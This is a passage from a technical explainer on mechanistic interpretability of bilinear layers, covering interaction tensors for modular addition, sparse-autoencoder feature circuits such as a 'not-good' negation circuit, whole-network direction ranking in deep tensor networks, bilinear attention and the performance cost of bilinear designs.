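sin(ω(a + b)) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb,

and D then combines them with the weights cos ωc and sin ωc. These two lines are the rule for multiplying the complex numbers cos ωa + i sin ωa and cos ωb + i sin ωb. The rule contains four products, but an old trick needs only three. Write u₁ and u₂ for the cosine and sine of ωa, and v₁ and v₂ for those of ωb. The hidden units are

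m₁ = u₁v₁, m₂ = u₂v₂, m₃ = (u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂),

and the two outputs are m₁ − m₂ and m₃ − m₁ − m₂.

To see that two units cannot do it, write the outputs as slices in these coordinates:

T₁ = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], T₂ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

If two hidden units were enough, then T₁ = Lᵀ diag(D₁)R and T₂ = Lᵀ diag(D₂)R, where all the matrices are 2 × 2. T₁ has an inverse, so L, R and diag(D₁) have inverses too. Multiplying T₂ by the inverse of T₁ gives

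T₁⁻¹T₂ = R⁻¹ diag(D₂/D₁) R,

where D₂/D₁ is the entrywise ratio. The eigenvalues of this product are the ratios, which are real numbers. But T₁⁻¹T₂ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] is a rotation by 90 degrees, with the eigenvalues i and −i. So two real hidden units are impossible, although two with complex weights would work.

Two hidden units can't approximate this tensor as closely as we like. Any sufficiently small change to its slices leaves the eigenvalues complex, so the error with two units can't fall below some positive amount. The earlier example of a tensor with multilinear rank (2, 2, 2) and CP rank 3 was milder, because two units could approximate it to any accuracy.

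Three units can also share the work equally. Let unit h apply the wave cos(ωa + φₕ) to a and the same wave to b, and let its output weights be cos(ωc + 2φₕ). Multiplying the three waves together gives

¼[cos(ω(a + b − c)) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φₕ) + cos(ω(a − b + c) + 2φₕ) + cos(ω(a − b − c) − 2φₕ)].

The first term is the signal, and it is the only one that doesn't depend on φₕ. With phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, the other terms cancel when we add up the units, leaving ¾ cos(ω(a + b − c)). Phases of 10°, 130° and 250° give exactly the same tensor from different hidden units.

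The need for a third unit also matters for theory. Yarotsky and colleagues wanted to derive how training proceeds, but the complex waves made this difficult, so they replaced the problem with one in which every wave has its own real weights. They point out that the two problems are not mathematically identical and assume that the main features of training carry over. The number of hidden units does not carry over, because their simplified table needs p units and the true one needs more. This follows from the same eigenvalue argument, since one slice times the inverse of another is a cyclic shift, which has complex eigenvalues. Three units per frequency and one for the constant are enough, which makes 7 for p = 5 and 169 for p = 113.

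### One input vector in place of two

A standard bilinear layer applies L and R to the same input vector, so that vector has to encode both numbers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained such a layer for p = 113 on the two one-hot vectors joined end to end, which gives 226 inputs.

The slice for each answer now consists of four blocks. Two identical ones (after symmetrisation) hold the weights between a value of a and a value of b. The other two hold the weights between two values of a and between two values of b. If Q is the slice and b′ = p + b is the position of b in the joint vector, the logit is

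Q(a, a) + Q(b′, b′) + 2Q(a, b′).

A valid input never contains two different values of a, so the weights between different values of a never affect an answer, and the same is true for b. These unused weights make up 25,312 of the 51,076 entries in each slice when p = 113. The tensor now describes the response to inputs that are not sums as well as the logits for valid inputs, and the unused weights can change its singular values.

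Even the weights that do affect the answers are not unique. For any a, adding 2 to Q(a, a) and subtracting 1 from both Q(a, b′) and its mirror image Q(b′, a) for every b leaves every logit unchanged. The function on all vectors determines the symmetrised tensor uniquely, but many such functions agree on the p² valid inputs.

If a network uses none of this freedom and has weights only between a and b, symmetrisation splits each weight between two entries, which lowers the singular values. In the example with p = 5 and one frequency, the output unfolding has the singular value 3.95 twice, down from 5.59. The input unfolding has 2.80 four times, because the waves over a and b are now equally strong. Its singular vectors may therefore mix a and b as well as the phases.

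The interaction matrix for a single answer has eigenvalues 1.25 and −1.25, each occurring twice. As with the product x₁x₂, the eigendecomposition turns each product of a wave over a and a wave over b into a difference of two squares. The individual eigenvectors are waves across both halves of the input, and a reader has to combine positive and negative terms to recognise the multiplication.

### What trained networks learn

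In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network with 512 ReLU units on all 529 sums for p = 23. Its weights closely follow the circle method. Each hidden unit's input weights form a single cosine wave, and its output weights form another with the same frequency and twice the phase. All 11 frequencies occur, the phases within each frequency are spread evenly, and the waves have similar heights. These are the shared-work units described above, with many more than three for each frequency.

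The network uses ReLU, so it is not bilinear, but He and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with x² after training. Absolute value and x⁴ also worked, while x and x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. Squaring makes the network a bilinear layer with L = R, so the tensor describes a function that solves the task, but not the original ReLU network.

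He and colleagues add the two one-hot vectors instead of joining them, so a hidden unit with the input weights θ computes

(θ(a) + θ(b))² = θ(a)² + θ(b)² + 2θ(a)θ(b).

The last term multiplies a by b, as the method requires. The squares do the same for a + a and b + b at half the strength, so the network also raises the logits of 2a and 2b. He and colleagues proved that, in the idealised case of evenly spread phases and equally strong frequencies, these false peaks are half as high as the correct one, measured from the common level of the other logits. The correct answer still has the highest logit, and larger weights can bring its softmax probability as close to 1 as we like.

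The same factor of two comes directly from the answer table. If T is the table and the input is eₐ + e_b, the layer returns 2 for the answer a + b, 1 for 2a and 1 for 2b. Comparing these outputs with the formula of He and colleagues shows that their idealised network, with its activation squared, has the answer table as its interaction tensor, apart from a scale and a constant.

The unfolded tensor of the idealised network has 22 equal singular values, so its SVD would not isolate any of the frequencies, although each hidden unit contains only one. In a real network, the frequencies differ slightly in strength, so the singular values are nearly equal. A Fourier transform, or a look at the rows of L, shows the structure immediately.

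Networks with spare units benefit from using every frequency because this widens the margin between the correct answer and the nearest wrong one. If the strengths add up to 1, a single frequency at p = 23 gives a margin of 1 − cos(2π/23) = 0.037. Spreading the same total over all 11 frequencies gives 1.045, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer. This calculation leaves out the false peaks. In experiments with a fixed number of units, He and colleagues also found the largest gap between right and wrong logits when all frequencies were present and the phases were evenly spread.

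The bilinear network of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 64 hidden units for p = 113, so its output unfolding has rank at most 64, compared with 113 for the exact table. Each frequency takes up two output directions, so the network can represent at most 32 of the 56 frequencies. The unfolding should be more informative here than for the exact table, because the spectrum cannot be flat across all 56.

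Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained this network on 60% of the sums and observed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets the others right. Accuracy on the remaining 40% jumped from chance to perfect, but the frequencies in the weights kept changing long after that. The frequencies and the similarity between the tensors of successive checkpoints settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps, when the loss also reached its lowest level. Two tensors taken after accuracy became perfect but before the frequencies settled could therefore differ in their frequencies, even though both networks answered every sum correctly.

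## What has the tensor shown in language models?

There is no table of correct answers for language to compare the tensor with, and a layer's inputs need interpreting first. In the digit classifiers, the embedding turns each eigenvector into a picture. But a bilinear layer in the middle of a language model receives several hundred numbers that earlier layers have computed, and no single number stands for a word or an idea.

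### Why the coordinates have no meaning of their own

The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Layers read from this vector and write to it by matrix multiplication, so we can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does. For a rotation matrix O, replace

x by Ox, L by LOᵀ, R by ROᵀ, D by OD,

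and treat every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way. Because OᵀO = I, the hidden units compute the same numbers as before, the layer returns Oy, and the model predicts the same next words. Reading notes on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* give this freedom as one reason why the residual stream is hard to interpret.

Rotating the coordinates changes the entries of T. In the two-input example, a 45-degree rotation turns the product x₁x₂ into half the difference of two squares, so the weight between two different inputs becomes two weights, each between an input and itself. A single entry of T in a language model therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Directions avoid this problem because they rotate along with the stream, but researchers still have to find meaningful ones. Words supply them at the model's input and output,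 and Pearce and colleagues used these to study the prediction of "swim" in their first experiments. Layers in the middle have no such ready-made list of meaningful directions.

### Rewriting the tensor in a dictionary's directions

Pearce and colleagues took the missing directions from sparse autoencoders. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions,

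x ≈ Σ_b z_b f_b,

where f_b is the direction of feature b. With one SAE at the input of the bilinear layer and another at its output, we can write T in terms of features. Let eₐ be the encoder direction of output feature a, so that eₐ·y is the feature's activation before the SAE's own nonlinearity, which keeps only the largest activations. Then

T̃ₐ_bc = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ eₐᵢ Tᵢⱼₖ f_bⱼ f_cₖ,

eₐ·y ≈ Σ_b Σ_c T̃ₐ_bc z_b z_c.

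Each entry of T̃ is the weight with which input features b and c together activate output feature a. The output side uses the encoder because the encoder determines when a feature fires. (In the paper by Pearce and colleagues, the output index is a in the first formula and c in the second, so anyone who copies both into code will mix up the modes.)

Their dictionaries had four times as many features as the stream has dimensions, or 2,048 features for a width of 512. T̃ then has 8.6 billion entries, 64 times as many as T. Sparsity makes this manageable, because with 30 features active at a token, only 465 of the 2.1 million distinct pairs (including each feature paired with itself) can contribute to an output feature there.

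The second formula is approximate because an SAE never rebuilds its input perfectly. Let x̂ be the reconstruction, r = x − x̂ the error, and Q the interaction matrix for eₐ. Multiplying out gives

xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQr + rᵀQr,

and T̃ covers only the first of these three terms. The weights between features are exact, but their sum misses whatever the dictionary missed.

When a dictionary has more features than dimensions, the same computation can also be described in several ways. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂, the dictionary could have three features, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. An SAE could write the input (1, 1) as the sum of the first two features, and the output of 1 would then come from an interaction between them. It could also write the input as √2 times the third feature, and the same output would then come from that feature interacting with itself.

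### Where the data come back in

The SAEs learned their directions from activations on about 150 million tokens of text. People then labelled the features by reading passages that activate them. Both steps depend on a dataset, and Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method in deep models. A phrase missing from the SAEs' training text may have no feature, so its effect can be present in T but not appear in T̃.

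The eigenvectors depend less on data than T̃ does. Finding them requires contracting T with eₐ and decomposing the resulting 512 × 512 matrix, so eₐ is the only vector in the calculation that comes from an SAE. The input dictionary is used afterwards to identify what the eigenvectors respond to.

### A circuit for "not good"

The main worked example is a circuit from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, after removing corrupted text and exact duplicates (about 20% of the stories). They say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are.

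The circuit computes two output features in layer 4, which Pearce and colleagues named not-good and not-bad after the phrases the model is about to complete. Both fire on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The not-good feature then makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the not-bad feature does the same for negative words like "bad" and "hurt". For instance, the not-good feature fires in a story where a mother warns that a ladder is not safe.

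The decoder directions of the two features are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of one line, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* points out. The layer itself needs only one direction. Logan Riggs, who trains language models built from bilinear layers, has suggested that gated layers favour storing two mutually exclusive things at opposite ends of the same line. A hidden unit can do this because it multiplies its output vector by a number that can be positive or negative.

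For the not-good feature, the strongest entries of T̃ link negative-sentiment features with negation features. These entries are positive and far larger than the typical interaction between two features (the standard deviation is 0.004), while each feature's entry with itself is negligible. A pair's contribution is proportional to the product of its two activations, so it is zero if either feature is inactive. Pearce and colleagues describe this as an AND operation: the story must be in a negative passage and the current word must be a negation. One positive-sentiment feature has interactions of the opposite sign, so together with a negation it pushes the output towards not-bad.

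Their text is inconsistent about the colours in the accompanying figure, though this does not affect the argument. It first describes the blue squares as features that boost negative words, then, a paragraph later, as positive-sentiment features. The first description must be right, because most of the input features they list for the circuit are negative, with labels such as "crashing and breaking", "dangerous actions" and "nervous / worried". The list also contains a feature for body parts, whose label fits neither description.

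The interaction matrix for not-good has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of nearly equal size and opposite sign is what a product gives, as with x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½. We can recover the two factors from the eigenvalues:

0.62(v₁·x)² − 0.66(v₂·x)² = (l·x)(r·x),

l = 0.79v₁ + 0.81v₂, r = 0.79v₁ − 0.81v₂.

The cosine similarity of l and r is (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66) = −0.03, so the two factors detect almost perpendicular patterns. The strongest part of the computation is equivalent to a single hidden unit, although the layer has 2,048 hidden units and may spread this computation over many of them. A feature that lies halfway between the two eigenvectors activates both equally, so their contributions nearly cancel. When a feature of the other kind is also active, the two features add along the positive eigenvector and subtract along the negative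 one, so the output is large.

Pearce and colleagues also projected two directions that do not come from an SAE onto the plane of these eigenvectors. One was the difference between the unembeddings of "bad" and "good", and the other was the layer's input when a text begins with "not". Each lay near the matching cluster of features. This supports the labels, since neither direction depends on how anyone interprets the SAE features.

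The two eigenvectors alone predict the activation of the not-good feature with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on the inputs where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation explained, about 44% and 58%. Much of what drives the feature lies outside the circuit, and the reported evidence is all correlational. A causal test, like the masks for the digit classifier, would remove the two eigenvectors and check whether the model still writes "not safe" where it should.

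### How many eigenvectors a typical feature needs

To find out whether the not-good feature was unusual, Pearce and colleagues approximated the output features of three models, using a few eigenvectors for each feature. One was the story model. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. One of these had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each model, they studied a layer about two thirds of the way through.

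The correlation between the approximation and the true activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. An earlier version of the paper tested only the story model and reported an average correlation of 0.67 with one eigenvector. With two, 69% of features were above 0.75. For nine features chosen at random from the largest model, the two-eigenvector correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75.

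An interaction matrix in the story model has 512 eigenvectors, so it is surprising that one or two can approximate a feature's activation so well. But correlation is a lenient measure here. It is computed only over inputs on which the feature is active, because Pearce and colleagues wanted to explain large activations and found that the many small ones obscured the signal. An approximation could therefore predict strong activation on thousands of inputs where the feature is inactive and still score well. Correlation also ignores scale, so an approximation that always returned half the true value would score 1.

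### What longer training of the autoencoder changes

An appendix to the same paper complicates the result. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs were wider than those in the main test, with 16 features per dimension. The researchers then used two eigenvectors to approximate each feature that fired at least ten times in 100,000 activations.

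| Relative training time | Mean correlation, two eigenvectors | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

"Loss recovered" usually measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the original, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with the output removed. Both standard measures improved by about a tenth, while the correlation more than tripled and was still rising at the end, by 0.07 in the last doubling.

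The layer and its tensor T were the same in all five cases, so whether an output feature has a simple interaction matrix depends on which directions the dictionary contains. The average of 0.65 from the main test therefore depends on the particular dictionaries as much as on the models. Someone choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would see little difference between the first dictionary and the last, but would conclude from one that the layer's computations are complicated and from the other that many of them are simple.

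The trend is also some evidence about the layer. SAE training does not favour simple interactions, since it uses only the layer's outputs and optimises the SAE to reconstruct them from a few features at a time. If longer training still moves the features towards directions that the layer computes with one or two strong eigenvectors, those directions probably reflect how the layer works. In the briefly trained SAEs, the features fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low, and the division disappeared with longer training. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near convergence.

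A less interesting explanation is possible too. Contraction is linear, so if an encoder direction consists of a good direction e plus some leftover noise n, its interaction matrix is

Q(e + n) = Q(e) + Q(n).

The noise adds its own interaction matrix, probably with many small eigenvalues, which two eigenvectors can't capture. Longer training might simply remove this noise, in which case the low correlations would be weak evidence about the layer and the high ones would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, longer training might change which inputs each feature fires on, and so which inputs count towards the correlation. But Pearce and colleagues found little relation between how often a feature fires and how well two eigenvectors approximate it, so the improvement is not just due to features becoming rarer. Repeating the measurement with random output directions would give a baseline for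 all of these numbers.

### The model's part and the dictionary's part

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* argues more generally that an autoencoder's features reflect the assumptions built into it rather than the structure of the data. A feature's meaning can also depend on which other features are active with it. The paper found a stable subspace with unstable directions by varying the built-in assumptions. Pearce and Sharkey, two of the researchers behind the negation circuit, also co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which ML Anthology lists for the same conference, ICLR 2025.

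A large dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In the negation circuit, crashes, dangers and worries each have their own feature, although the layer treats them similarly when it computes not-good. The top eigenvectors group these features into a common pattern, which Pearce and colleagues say partly resolves the splitting. A different dictionary might divide negative sentiment differently, but the eigenvectors would stay the same as long as the output direction did.

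Features also reflect the model they come from. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied SAE features of the ordinary language model families Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 from the weights alone, and checked their claims by removing selected features. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the share of features with a semantic role followed a U-shape across the layers. In models with two separate matrices, the pattern split. Features that reflected only the dictionary's training objective would not be expected to depend on this detail of the model. Liu and Deng also found that some features have a computational role inherited from that objective, and they criticise the usual practice of looking for a meaning in every feature. An entry of T̃ can be exact and still connect two features whose role comes from the training objective.

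### Toy languages with known rules

In 2026 Riggs proposed avoiding the dictionary problem by training tensor-transformers on an invented language. In these models both the MLPs and the attention layers work by multiplication alone. The text would be generated from a few rules that researchers already know transformers can learn. Because the rules are known, anyone can check whether a method recovers them from the weights, as with modular addition. The rules can also be made harder step by step, for example by adding nested brackets or dependencies between distant words.

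Riggs gave an early example with a two-layer model. In the model's language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and other names have their own verbs. Four further rules link words that can be several positions apart, such as "beach", then "big", then "at". The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices showed each name's verb preferences. Two of the four long-distance rules appeared as clear positive weights in the attention layers. The other two appeared as negative weights, because the model multiplied a negative attention score by a negative output to get a positive effect. A hidden unit has the same sign ambiguity, since (−l·x)(−r·x) equals (l·x)(r·x).

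This model has only attention layers, so it has no bilinear MLP and no interaction tensor of the kind discussed here. The name-and-verb rule is an even weaker test, because a product of two matrices was enough to read it. The example shows that a reader who knows the rules can find them in the weights, but not whether someone without that knowledge could have worked them out.

Riggs had earlier been fairly hopeful. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* calls it debatable whether researchers can fully reverse-engineer such models, but leans towards yes. In a later post, Riggs was trying to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks in tensor networks, and still found it very hard despite having every tool of linear algebra available. Riggs could not yet reverse-engineer a tensor-transformer the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with about 124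 million parameters, and so was not yet willing to present these models as a safer alternative to ordinary ones. The post argues that tensor networks are the easier case, and that anyone who can't solve a task there is confused about something more basic than activation functions.

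## Does the method extend to deeper and ordinary networks?

So far, each tensor has described a single bilinear layer, sometimes one taken from a deeper model. Most networks have many layers, and nearly all use other activation functions. A stack of bilinear layers still has an exact tensor, but it quickly becomes too large to write down, so researchers have to analyse it in pieces. Networks with other activation functions have no exact tensor, so researchers have to change the network or accept an approximation.

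### How the tensor grows with depth

Suppose a first layer with tensor T turns x into y, and a second layer with tensor T′ turns y into z. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of products of two entries of y, and each entry of y is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Substituting one into the other, with indices in brackets for readability, gives

z(m) = Σ [Σₐ Σ_b T′(m, a, b) T(a, j, k) T(b, p, q)] x(j) x(k) x(p) x(q),

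where the outer sum runs over j, k, p and q. The expression in square brackets is an entry of a fifth-order tensor, with one mode for the output and four for the inputs. Every further layer doubles the number of inputs in each product. A stack of N layers therefore computes a polynomial of degree 2ᴺ, and its tensor has order 2ᴺ + 1. At a width of 256:

| Layers | Degree | Order | Entries in the full tensor | Entries in the separate layer tensors |
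|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.1 trillion | 33.6 million |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 50.3 million |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ | 67.1 million |

The last column shows the solution. The formula can be drawn as a tree with the last layer's tensor at the top. Each of that tensor's two input legs joins a copy of the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. A three-layer tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tensors, but all the copies at one level are identical, so only three tensors need to be stored. Dooms and colleagues call a network of this kind a χ-net.

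The 1 appended to the input matters more in a deep network. A three-layer stack without it can compute only terms of degree exactly 8. Appending the 1 lets some of the factors in a product be 1, so the stack can also compute terms of every lower degree. Dooms and colleagues point out that real tasks often depend on terms of low degree.

Depth also breaks a convenient property of the single layer, whose symmetrised tensor depends only on the function it computes. Take the identity

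(x₁² + x₂²)² = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂)².

One two-layer network could compute this function by squaring a single output of its first layer, and another could do so by adding the squares of two first-layer outputs. Even with every layer symmetrised, the squared entries of the full tensor add up to 4 in the first network and 8 in the second. Averaging over all orderings of the four inputs would remove the difference, but the result would no longer be a tree that takes little memory to store. Singular values computed from the tree can therefore depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

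### Ranking directions across the whole stack

The SVD of one layer ranks directions by the weights in that layer, but a direction with large weights may hardly matter if the next layer does not use it. Dooms and colleagues developed an algorithm that ranks the directions on each wire (a leg that joins two tensors in the tree) by their weight in the whole network.

The algorithm first works upwards from the input. It flattens each layer's tensor into its output unfolding and factors the result as T₍₁₎ = AB, where A is a square matrix and the rows of B are perpendicular and have length one. B takes the layer's place, and A moves into both inputs of the next layer:

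T′(m, a, b) becomes Σ_c Σ_d T′(m, c, d) A(c, a) A(d, b).

The network computes the same function as before. But BBᵀ is now the identity matrix at every layer, so multiplying any branch of the tree by its own transpose also gives the identity.

The algorithm then works downwards from the output, computing a Gram matrix for each wire. As with a single layer, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues give the singular vectors and squared singular values of an unfolding. Here the unfolding is of the full tensor, with the branch below that wire on one side and everything else on the other. At the top, the Gram matrix is UᵀU, where U is the unembedding after it has absorbed the last A. If G is the Gram matrix at a layer's output, the one at either of its inputs is

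G′(j, j′) = Σᵢ Σᵢ′ Σₖ B(i, j, k) G(i, i′) B(i′, j′, k).

The formula contains two copies of the layer, and the sum over k joins their second inputs directly. This is valid because the branches below those inputs multiply to the identity. Symmetrised layers have the same Gram matrix at both inputs, so one calculation per layer is enough.

The two-input example network, with outputs y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² + x₂², shows what this adds. Give it a second layer that computes z = y₁² + y₂². That layer treats y₁ and y₂ alike, so its own singular values are tied and can't rank them. The first layer's slices have norms 0.707 and 1.414, so the upward pass replaces y₁ by 0.707a and y₂ by 1.414b, which turns the second layer into

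z = ½a² + 2b².

The Gram matrix between the layers is now [[1/4, 0], [0, 4]]. Its singular values are ½ and 2, so they are no longer tied. One step further down, the formula gives [[2.125, 0], [0, 2.125]] for the inputs, which are tied because of the task's symmetry. The diagonal entries of each matrix add up to 4.25, which is the sum of the squared entries of the full fifth-order tensor, found without building it.

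Finally, the algorithm truncates the network by keeping only the strongest directions on each wire. Dropping y₁ in the example leaves z ≈ (x₁² + x₂²)² and loses 0.25 of the 4.25, or about 6%.

Dooms and colleagues also bound the truncation error. A three-layer tree has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 wires, and the relative error of the tensor stays below ε if truncation removes at most ε²/15 of the total squared singular values at each wire. For an error of 10%, that is about 0.07% per wire. (The printed condition uses the squared norm of the Gram matrix, which sums the fourth powers of the singular values and so would allow too much truncation.) The bound covers the tensor's entries. They leave the possible effect on the loss or accuracy for later work.

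The running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of width. Memory is usually the tighter limit, because the algorithm stores each layer's full tensor. The same recursion can compute similarity scores between two networks, which the next section covers.

### A classifier of house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on a three-layer network of width 256, trained to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They converted the photographs to greyscale and added noise during training, and the network reached an accuracy of about 85%. Removing about 70% of the directions on its wires did not reduce the accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly.

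An ordinary SVD of each layer would have missed most of this structure. Counting directions in a way that gives little weight to small singular values, they found:

| Wire, from the input up | SVD of each layer alone | Whole-network ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The numbers for the first two wires are low because the first two layers mostly added patterns together. Interactions with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the norm of those layers, and multiplying a feature by 1 is a linear operation. Most of the multiplication of one pattern by another took place in the third layer.

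Because the network was nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could also interpret it. They computed each digit's eigenvectors from the third layer and traced them back to the pixels as if the first two layers were linear. The whole-digit patterns mentioned earlier were usually the strongest positive eigenvectors, and the second strongest showed the digit's most prominent stroke. These pictures helped explain individual predictions. One photograph of a 3 resembled a 9, and an eigenvector for 9 made the largest positive contribution, but many small negative terms lowered the score for 9 to slightly below the score for 3.

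It is less clear whether the method can read a network that relies on its depth. One bilinear layer already reached 83.8% on this dataset and three reached 85.4%, while a linear model reached only 23%. So nearly all of the accuracy came from a single quadratic step, and the eighth-degree terms the architecture allows may have contributed little. Replacing the first two layers with linear maps and measuring the accuracy again would settle this, but the paper reports no such test. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with interactions that span several layers to be harder to understand.

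During truncation, the loss fell after they had removed about 90% of the directions, then rose sharply when they removed more. They could not explain this, but suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, so that removing only part of the tail disrupts the network while removing all of it helps.

### Attention, residual connections and normalisation

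A transformer needs attention layers as well as MLPs. For each position t in a text, attention computes a weighted sum of vectors from the positions s up to and including t. The weight of each s comes from a score that compares the two positions, and standard attention passes the scores through a softmax, which no polynomial reproduces exactly. In bilinear attention, the version that Riggs uses, the weight is the product of two separate scores:

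o(t) = Σₛ (x(t)ᵀ A x(s)) (x(t)ᵀ C x(s)) W x(s).

Here A, C and W are products of the layer's weight matrices. Every term contains x(t) twice and x(s) three times, so the layer has degree 5 and its tensor has order 6. Adding a bilinear MLP after it doubles the degree to 10. Stacking twelve such blocks would give a degree of 10¹², so only the tree form is useful for a transformer.

Bilinear attention can take less computation on long texts. If the two scores are q₁·k₁ and q₂·k₂, their product equals a single dot product between two longer vectors, one listing every product of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂, and the other doing the same for k₁ and k₂. This lets a program sum over the positions s before it brings in t, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. With vectors of 128 entries, the saving begins at roughly 128² = 16,384 tokens. But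 beyond that length, bilinear attention can express fewer patterns than softmax attention, because the rank of its matrix of weights can't exceed 16,384.

Residual connections fit into the tensor through the appended 1, in a deep network as in a single layer. They add terms of lower degree without raising the highest one. With a single number x as the input, two layers that each return their input plus its square compute y = x + x² and then

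z = y + y² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴.

Normalisation is harder to handle. Doubling the input of a three-layer stack multiplies its output by 256, so deep stacks need a way to keep values in range during training. Dooms and colleagues divided all vectors by one average size. After training, that average is fixed, so they multiplied the scaling factor into the neighbouring weight matrix. Their network is therefore an exact tensor network, even though it was trained with normalisation.

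Language models usually divide each vector by its own size instead, so the divisor changes with the input. The effect is limited in a layer without biases, because dividing x by s divides the whole output by s² and leaves its direction unchanged. With biases or a residual connection, the linear terms are divided by s and the quadratic terms by s², so their relative size varies with the input. Riggs's models also normalise the vectors that go into the attention scores, so by Riggs's account a small part of each model is not a tensor network.

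### What a bilinear design costs

If bilinear networks performed much worse than ordinary ones, few people would train them just to make them readable. Pearce and colleagues compared three six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories. The models differed only in the MLP's gate, which is ReLU(Lx) in the ReGLU variant. Lower losses are better:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
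|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

After the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, so it gave the correct next token about 1.6% less probability on average. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer epochs to reach the same loss. At equal training time the difference almost disappeared, because a bilinear layer has no activation function to compute. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient software for the other two models could restore the difference.

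The extra 6% of training data is easy to supply when text is plentiful, but may be impossible to supply when data are scarce. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks kept improving with more passes through the same images, while bilinear networks sometimes did not. On house numbers, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal.

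Riggs trained four larger models, each with about 500 million parameters, on web text until they reached a loss of 3.0. Each combined either a SwiGLU or a bilinear MLP with either softmax or bilinear attention. Changing only the MLP made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear parts needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

Several things make that 4% uncertain. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. It also ran much more slowly because softmax attention has highly optimised software, but Riggs's comparison assumes equal speed per step. In earlier runs with smaller models, the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs attributes this to training settings tuned for softmax attention at that size, and doesn't take it as evidence that tensor variants improve with scale. Riggs's overall estimate for this kind of attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than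 softmax.

For MLPs alone, these runs agree with Shazeer's finding that bilinear layers perform nearly as well as the best gated ones. The models tested were all far smaller than commercial models, which have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*.

### Turning a trained model into a bilinear one

Most existing models use SwiGLU. Their three MLP matrices fit into one three-way array, but that array is not an interaction tensor, because the weight a SwiGLU unit gives to a pair changes with the input. A single unit computes Swish(a)·b, where Swish(a) is a times the sigmoid of a. In a bilinear layer, the weight of the pair ab is the second derivative with respect to a and b, which is the same for every input. For the SwiGLU unit, this derivative is 0.5 at a = 0, 0.93 at a = 1 and −0.09 at a = −2.

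The stacked array also leaves out the activation function, so a SwiGLU layer, a ReGLU layer and a bilinear layer with the same three matrices have the same array but compute different functions. The array can still help compress a model, since compression only requires storing the matrices in less space.

Pearce and colleagues instead changed the model itself. Swish belongs to a family of functions with a parameter β,

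Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz),

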